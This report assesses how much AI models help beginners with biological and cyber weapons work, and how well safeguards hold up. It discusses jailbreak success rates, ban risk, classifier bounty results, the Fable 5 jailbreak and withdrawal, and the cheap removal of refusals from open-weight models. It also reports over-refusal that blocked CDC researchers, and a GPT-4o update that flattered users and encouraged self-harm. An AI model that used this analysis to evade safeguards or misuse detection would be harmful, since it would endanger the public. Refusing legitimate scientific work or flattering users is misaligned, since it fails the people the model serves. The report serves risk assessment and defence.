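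In June 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. In a chemical weapons exercise, people with doctorates but no relevant expertise did significantly better with the model than a similar group with only the internet. Their plans looked plausible on paper, but depended on unproven physics and on scaling up production, which the model could not solve. In a biological exercise, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan still had critical gaps.

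In another exercise, about defending rice against a hypothetical engineered disease, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all the teams with one. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not directly measure uplift over the internet. It does suggest that a model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, at least for someone with a doctorate who is working alongside an expert model user.

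Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own products, but the same reports include unflattering findings. They describe the models as overconfident, prone to needlessly complicated designs and poor at challenging a user's bad idea. Outside evidence points to the same weakness. In a small 2025 study by Kevin Esvelt, biologists who had to predict the effects of an unfamiliar kind of bacterium did slightly worse with a model than without one, mostly because the model's invented facts misled them.

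### Laboratory work

Participants in all these trials produced text. According to a post from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, it was still unclear in early 2025 whether beginners could use models to do laboratory work that they could not do otherwise. The post's author helped run a trial to test this with Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

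The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Between June and August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet, including textbooks, scientific papers and videos, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came fairly close to measuring the help those classifiers would withhold.

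Participants had five tasks. The first was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The next three formed the core of the trial: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling two specified pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The last was to measure RNA. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

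Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better at four of the five individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also mastered the task about six days sooner.

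So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is compatible with very different effects. One more success in the model group would have made the two groups practically equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% would finish with the internet and 40.4% with models. They also cite a survey in which specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% with the internet and 27% with models. Because the completion rate was so low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from about one person in 15 to one in eight. Such a doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

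Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that someone with a language model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that language models help at all at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. They also broke four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of them.

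This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do in a laboratory, but it cannot distinguish well between no effect and a moderate one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a supplied protein fragment. The results somewhat favoured the group with a model, but ten people are far too few to show whether the model helped.

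The internet-only group in the Active Site trial did surprisingly well at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to depend on skills learned from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The baseline therefore includes video as well as text, and free videos may already teach some of what written methods leave out.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using models and could not use them outside the sessions. In other ways the work was easier than it would be for someone acting alone, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board.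 The registered plan and blind assessment make it unlikely that the Forum's involvement affected the outcome.

### Why did better answers not lead to more success?

Models can more than triple the accuracy of beginners' answers yet make so little difference at the bench partly because most of the answers are still wrong. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were wrong more than four times out of five. Even when they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A mistake that would lose one mark on a test can waste several days in a laboratory and spoil everything that follows.

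Another explanation is the tacit-knowledge thesis, which holds that beginners lack practical skill that written advice cannot supply. Many people read the Active Site results this way when they came out. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) test this explanation using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They did the work for SecureBio and RAND, where others had already questioned the thesis.

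They looked at the task of assembling DNA, the only one of the five in which the model group did slightly worse. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them, which is desk work that a good model should be able to help with. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, which suggested that the problem was their lab technique.

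But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 (41%) did. Some of the other 31 would probably have failed anyway, and those who chose correctly may have been more careful to begin with. Still, about half of the group went wrong before manual skill could matter. The conversations show that the models often gave incorrect advice.

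How people used the models may also have contributed. Forty per cent of the model group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

How long the trial's result stays relevant depends on which explanation matters more, because better models can correct bad advice about DNA but can do much less to improve someone's manual lab skills.

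### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and answer badly worded questions much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because beginners often do not know how to ask. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That is a reasonable inference, but it is based on giving newer models the old problems, which is weak evidence of whether a person would carry out the better advice correctly.

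Other tests also show rapid improvement. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the OpenAI model outperformed every model it had previously tested on three of its four tests of biological knowledge. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many of the tasks in such tests are no longer informative. The recent gains are mostly in the difficult tasks that researchers consider most relevant to real risks. These gains are a reason to distrust any estimate of uplift based on 2025 models, including the modest estimate from the Active Site trial.

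Both laboratory trials also used only beginners, leaving out the experts who might benefit most. Experts were tested only on writing plans and answering questions. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 performed better the more its users knew. An experienced biologist who can spot a wrong answer and already knows how to handle cells might gain much more in the laboratory than the students in Cambridge did.

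Even a large gain in laboratory skill would not raise the risk of an attack by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are opinions from a group that had overestimated how many participants would finish, but the smaller rise in risk makes sense because an attacker must also obtain materials and avoid being caught.

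## How well do restrictions on closed models withstand jailbreaks?

The biologists who planned with Mythos Preview and the beginners in the Active Site trial used models without some of their usual safeguards. Outside a study, someone who wants a closed model to give the help those safeguards block has to jailbreak it first. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has jailbroken every leading model it tested. But jailbreaks differ greatly in how much of the withheld help they recover and how much effort they take.

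### What makes a jailbreak a good substitute?

A narrow jailbreak may be enough for someone with a single question, but a long project calls for a universal one. Testers often measure the difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak in hours of expert work. This measure can understate the difficulty for beginners, who may never find a jailbreak that takes an expert five hours. It can also overstate how hard it is to obtain one, because if someone posts the jailbreak on a public forum, beginners may be able to use it within minutes.

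The quality of the answers matters too, because many jailbreaks make a model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), measured this with Claude Opus 4 on a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Guessing would give about 25%, so the second jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and its user would probably do better with a weaker model that answers freely. The researchers warn, however, that the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers can find others that do less damage.

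The operator of a closed model can ban users and change the safeguards, so a jailbreak also has to go unnoticed and keep working for as long as the project lasts.

### Why a high success rate can coexist with good protection

Many tests report only the share of attempts that succeed and leave out the risk of a ban. Suppose a project needs 40 answers from a closed model, and out of every 100 attempts with a certain jailbreak, 60 produce an answer, 30 fail without consequences, and 10 fail and get the user banned.

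Even with a 60% success rate, the user gets only six answers on average before the ban. Leaving aside failures without consequences, each attempt has a 60/70 chance of producing an answer rather than a ban, so the chance of getting all 40 answers from one account is (60/70)^40, or about 0.2%. The table compares this case with two other invented cases.

| Attempts that succeed | Attempts that lead to a ban | Average answers before a ban | Chance of 40 answers from one account |
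|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 94% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 45% |

The model that complies only 5% of the time is much easier to exploit than the one in the first row, at least for someone willing to make about 800 attempts.

The protection in the first row depends on how hard it is to get another account. The user would lose about seven accounts during the project, which is a nuisance if anyone can open one with an email address but a serious obstacle if the operator checks identities. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. They aren't once someone has a universal jailbreak that the operator cannot detect, because nearly every later attempt then works.

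If attackers aren't banned, they can keep trying, so even a small success rate adds up. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) finds that sophisticated attackers using prompt injection succeed about half the time when they get ten tries. If the tries were independent, that would be a success rate of about 7% per try. Prompt injection usually means planting instructions in material that a model reads, so the figure does not measure how well biology safeguards work.

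### How safety classifiers have performed in tests

Anthropic published its first classifier tests in early 2025. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who could break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the protection increased the computation needed by 23.7%, and the model refused another 0.38% of harmless requests.

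Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Cunningham and colleagues built a newer system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the graders' criteria as an unguarded model's answer did. The testers found one "high-risk" flaw, a jailbreak that works on more than five of the eight questions, and finding it took 30 hours. They found no jailbreak that worked on all eight.

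The newer system had the lowest rate of flaws among the systems that Anthropic compared, but the numbers are small. An older system had 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the newer system would have turned up three or four on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The newer system is probably more robust, but this comparison does not firmly establish that.

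A long, unsuccessful search by participants in a reward programme is weak evidence about what a skilled team could do. According to a footnote, participants had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the newer system's immediate predecessor, but more expert testers outside the programme found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

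The tests may also understate the protection in one respect, because the participants had permission to keep trying. They averaged about 114 attempts an hour, which would come to more than 3,400 over 30 hours. An operator that monitors its traffic has a good chance of noticing an ordinary customer who makes that many attempts.

False alarms and computing overhead have also fallen. Anthropic ran the newer system in the background on real traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. It adds roughly 1% to the computation required. Anthropic says this refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's, but most of that drop came before the redesign. Cunningham and colleagues report that a later version of the old system already refused only 0.073% of requests.

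These low rates come from a classifier with a fairly narrow target. Fable 5 launched with a much wider safety margin, and its users were blocked far more often. Wide margins can also hinder urgent work. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. A developer can make jailbreaks harder by blocking more, but much of the burden falls on legitimate users.

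### What outside testers have found

The AI Security Institute's experts are probably a better guide to what a capable attacker could do. Davies reports that they needed about five hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies seem to have concentrated their defences on the misuse that would do the most harm.

The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* limits the claim to certain kinds of malicious request.

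Seven hours is still only about one working day, so it would hardly delay a state weapons programme that employs people as skilled as the testers. The same defences might stop a beginner, who would have to wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak. The testers also get better with practice, so the trend in their times may understate how much the defences improved.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's explanation that the variation is "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" goes into defences. This is somewhat encouraging because companies can improve their defences by investing in them, but they can also neglect them.

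The US networking company Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and its results, reported in July 2026, suggest that protection still varies widely. Its researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, and their success rates ranged from 8% to 88%. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

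The Next Web concludes that the gap between how models should behave and how they do is "measured in sentences". That seems too strong for a model that resisted 92% of the attempts. The article also doesn't measure how detailed or accurate the answers were, and textbooks contain a good deal of information about biological weapons. Cisco's result is compatible with the much better figures from Anthropic, whose researchers counted only detailed answers and looked for jailbreaks that worked across several questions. Success rates also don't reflect the risk of being banned, and OpenAI has banned users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons.

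The width of Cisco's range matters more than either end of it, because a person refused by one chatbot can try another. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues could do this, and 89.6% of those with access to models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. A company's strong defences achieve less if a competitor's model is easy to jailbreak and nearly as capable.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

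In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to force Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. The jailbreak concerned cybersecurity, not biology, but the dispute over it was largely about whether other models already gave the same help, as Anthropic argued.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, alongside Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted partners could use. Before the launch, outside testers in a reward programme had spent more than 1,000 hours testing the cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

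The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., covered the company's own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the order in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos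 5* as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. They also complained about Anthropic's response. The government had told the company that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI, and a source familiar with the calls said that Anthropic brushed off the initial concerns. A source close to the company denied this, saying that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and offered no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

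Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the company also warned that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish", while the security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its models as dangerous.

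The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement does not show whether the original jailbreak was as serious as officials had said.

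### Did other models already give the same help?

Anthropic's evidence is quite good for the examples it reported. When it gave weaker models code with the same flaws, many of them found the flaws too, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Kimi matters most because it is a Chinese open-weight model. The US government could in principle restrict the American closed models as well, but it can't recall copies of Kimi. People could therefore still produce these particular results after losing access to Fable 5.

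Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report on the jailbreak at Anthropic's request and said she was not being paid. Willison (2026) quotes her from *The Atlantic* as saying that this was "the model working as intended" for defensive work.

But identical answers on a few examples do not show that the jailbreak unlocks nothing more. If the examples were easy, both strong and weak models would solve them, and the comparison could not distinguish a jailbreak that works only for easy tasks from one that unlocks everything. To settle that dispute, someone would have to try the same method on tasks that only a model of Fable's class can do. Anthropic writes that the method exposed no such capabilities, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong. This supports the company's reading, but it is the company's own account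 of what the researchers concluded.

The reply also raises the question of why Fable 5 blocks these tasks, since blocking them prevents little harm if weaker models do them freely. Anthropic answers that the block is part of the safety margin, which is also meant to keep a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier from reaching the dangerous requests. On this view, the Amazon method was a minor jailbreak and the margin worked as intended. The design is reasonable, but it leaves the developer to decide which successful jailbreaks count as failures.

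Anthropic has proposed a common way to make that decision and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily other people could obtain it. The first criterion incorporates the substitution argument, because a jailbreak scores low on it if weaker models can do the same. The criteria omit the chance that the operator catches the user, which mattered more than the success rate in the invented example.

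The defence that other models offer the same help would probably fail for a biological jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious person biological capabilities that were unavailable elsewhere. If so, someone who got past the biology safeguards could obtain help that neither Opus nor Kimi provides. The defence would also be harder to check. Programmers can run the code that several models write for the same task, but comparing biological advice takes specialists and perhaps laboratory work.

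### Anthropic's pause on new releases

By November 2026, Anthropic no longer thought its classifiers were good enough for its next models. On November 30, its chief executive set out a series of voluntary restraints in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including a pause on the general release of new frontier models until the company could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

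In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the training delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as alignment, security and safeguards.

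A jailbreak gives access to whatever the model behind the safeguards can do, so a failure rate that is tolerable for one model may be too high for a stronger one, especially if nothing else available is nearly as capable. The release pause therefore does not necessarily mean that the classifiers had become worse. Amodei referred to misuse in general, so his wording does not show whether biology or cybersecurity was the greater worry.

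Amodei's admission is more informative than another favourable test result would have been, because a company has little reason to understate how well its safeguards work. The cost of the restraint is less clear. Amodei described the delays as costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after his announcement.

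## What happens to restrictions when a model's weights are public?

Because Anthropic runs its models itself, it could add a classifier to Fable 5, cut off access on the government's order and hold back later models. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this control over the published version. The only restrictions that remain in the downloaded model come from refusal training and any filtering of the training data.

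### What the developer can no longer do

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch.

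A jailbreak that works on a published model will also always work on that version, whereas Anthropic was able to train a new classifier against the method that Amazon reported. The user can keep trying without being noticed or banned, so in the invented example of a project that needs 40 answers, even a jailbreak that works 5% of the time would eventually produce all of them.

This permanence is also why many people want open-weight models. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it because no provider can change or withdraw it. A biologist whose questions Fable 5 stopped answering might value all of these benefits.

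### What it costs to remove the remaining safeguards

Undoing refusal training costs much less than building a capable model. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), the article that presents Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, cites a case in which it cost less than $200 to cut a model's refusal rate to about 1%. The model had 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) describes another experiment, in which about an hour of computing on a consumer graphics card made an older Llama model comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused.

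For comparison, the AI company Reflection used 10,500 specialised chips for four weeks on one stage of training Beam, an open-weight model it released in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this stage as a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving scores. If all the chips ran throughout, the stage took about 7 million chip-hours. The models and chips differ, so the comparison shows only the rough scale of the gap.

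Large models are harder to alter, but size has not prevented it. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that removal has been demonstrated on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. When the article appeared in July 2026, it was not publicly known whether the newest and largest models would resist removal.

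The evidence on the quality of altered models is mixed. The same article warns that they can perform measurably worse than the originals, but the experiments cited in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found little loss on general benchmarks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a medium-sized open-weight model, describes the developer's test of versions with refusals removed. These versions produced realistic-looking instructions for chemical and other weapons, but none of the instructions examined was sufficient by itself or went beyond what is on the web. That is reassuring about Apertus, but the developer considered this kind of testing more important for stronger models and did not test for biological weapons.

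Jailbreaks can also make answers worse, but someone with an altered open-weight model can compare several versions and keep using the best one.

### How far altered models have spread

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched a large public site for language models whose names, labels or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened or removed their safeguards. It found 8,608 repositories, the pages from which people download models. In tests of a selected few, altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unaltered models. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion.

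The 8,608 figure is a better measure of how common the practice is than of how dangerous it is. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes many models that people altered for fiction or companionship. Several repositories can also hold the same model in different formats. But the census covers only one site and misses unpublished altered models. The unsafe requests concerned election disinformation, crime and evading regulations, so the compliance rates may not apply to requests about biological weapons.

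The top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so the site could in principle make altered models much less visible by acting against a fairly small number of accounts. That would mostly affect casual users, because other people could upload their stored copies elsewhere. Download counts also don't measure how many people have such a model, since one person may download it repeatedly, while a hosting company may download it once and serve it to thousands.

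### How often unaltered models refuse

Users don't need to remove a model's safeguards if it answers dangerous requests anyway. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests whether models do this, using 542 requests written by 15 specialists with doctorates. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts the requests into three tiers. The most dangerous tier has 249 requests that a model should refuse for all ordinary users. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which SecureBio would open to verified scientists but not the general public. A model should answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects.

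The researchers put each request to 52 models ten times, and three other language models judged whether the response contained what the user had asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, refused 96.4% of the requests in the two restricted tiers. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6%. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 restricted requests, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388, so a person would have gained little by trying several models.

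Stricter models also refused more harmless requests. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of them, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. The harmless requests it refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, so these refusals mainly affect people who work in fields such as virology and biosafety.

Some closed models are permissive. Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1% of the restricted requests, and the GPT-4 generation refused between 11% and 26%. But operators can change a closed model's refusal rate after release. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test in July 2026, the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% since May. By then, almost all of its refusals came from checks in Google's service, which would not be included if the model were downloaded. Over the same period, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, so operator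 control does not guarantee tighter restrictions.

Newer open-weight models refuse more often. Reflection ran the same requests on 13 open-weight models for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and three refused more than half of the requests.

| Model | Weights | Restricted requests refused, according to Marshall and colleagues | Restricted requests refused, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* |
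|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | Not tested |
| Muse Glimmer | Open | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Beam | Open | Not tested | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | 61.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | At most 35.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | Below 30% | At most 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | Not tested |

The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, since gpt-oss-120b scored 14 points higher in Reflection's test than in SecureBio's. Reflection used different judges, including gpt-oss-120b itself. If Beam's score is too high by the same amount, Beam refuses about half of the restricted requests. The progress is probably real, because Muse Glimmer and Beam both outscored gpt-oss-120b under the same judges. Beam still answered 97.2% of the harmless requests. But all these results are for the models as released, before anyone has altered them.

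Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published earlier in 2026, is a more typical case. It refused fewer than 30% of the restricted requests, but it also answered slightly fewer of the harmless ones than most models did. Its answers were probably not the best available. Digital Today reports that K2.5 scored about 200 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro on a general capability index from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If that index uses the same scale as CAISI's later work, V4 Pro had roughly three times the odds of solving a given task.

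### Are the answers any good?

BioTIER records only whether a model answers, so a confident but wrong answer counts the same as a correct one. Reflection's other tests suggest that open-weight models can often answer correctly. On SecureBio's test of practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. On the written part of the virology troubleshooting test, the best model scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts.

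A model that answers test questions well may not help a beginner much, as the Active Site trial showed. Reflection ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to recreate a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. An expert gave zero points to nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person's 56 points made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

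The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model materially helps novices. That is plausible for most people with so little time, since many participants scored zero. But nobody in the trial worked without a model, so it did not measure uplift over web search. The person who scored 56 also matters, because a risk assessment has to consider the few people who do unusually well, and ten people per group are too few to estimate how common they are.

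### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual measure of the gap is the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an equally capable open-weight model. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute put this lag at four to seven months for cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate comes from matching pairs of models. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute considers the longer exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they resemble a real project more closely. An open-weight model may therefore be a better substitute for a closed model on single questions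 than on sustained work.

A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. The institute warned that its estimate did not predict when open-weight models would match the gains Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model tested soon afterwards, reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models achieved it for 20 flaws on average.

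However, the two agencies tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of ten newer models, found a similar pattern. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw, while none of the three open-weight models refused more than ten times. A weaker model that answers is already more useful to someone who cannot get past a closed model's refusal.

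Measures of general ability give lags of similar length. CAISI estimated in May 2026 that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. The blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) cites a figure of about four months from Epoch AI, a research group. CAISI compares countries, whereas Epoch AI compares open-weight models with the frontier, and the two use different collections of tests.

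Benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. In *Import AI 465*, Clark notes that Kimi K3 has exceptionally strong scores but some brittleness, and suspects that Moonshot tuned it for common benchmarks. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark has an interest in that conclusion, but Kimi K3's results in the government tests are consistent with it.

### Does the lag hold for biology?

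The AI Security Institute states that its cybersecurity results do not measure other abilities, and there are good reasons to expect biology to differ. Developers can train a model on millions of programming tasks because a program can check within seconds whether code works, whereas checking biological advice may take weeks in a laboratory. Reflection built Beam mainly for programming, reasoning and work as an agent, and companies with such priorities could fall further behind in biology than in cybersecurity.

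The lag could also be shorter for questions that the literature answers, because every developer can train on published biology. Open-weight models may take longer to match skills such as predicting unpublished results, at which models of Fable's class beat specialised protein models. If so, the lag depends on the request. A single model's ability can also vary by task, as with Beam, which came first of 13 in the test on human pathogens but eleventh in a DNA design task.

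Distillation could also make the lag differ between fields. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects Kimi K3's weak cybersecurity results with an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot trained on answers from Anthropic's models. A model trained this way would learn least about the subjects on which the original refuses to answer. If this explains the weak results, Anthropic's biology restrictions slow down open-weight models as well as its own users. But this is only a hypothesis, and developers have other sources of biological data.

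A biology-specific estimate of the lag should be possible, since SecureBio has introduced a Bio Capabilities Index that it says uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strict closed models offer little security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available, but it relies on the general lag estimate of around four months. The argument is sound if the lag in biology is similar, which the general estimate cannot establish.

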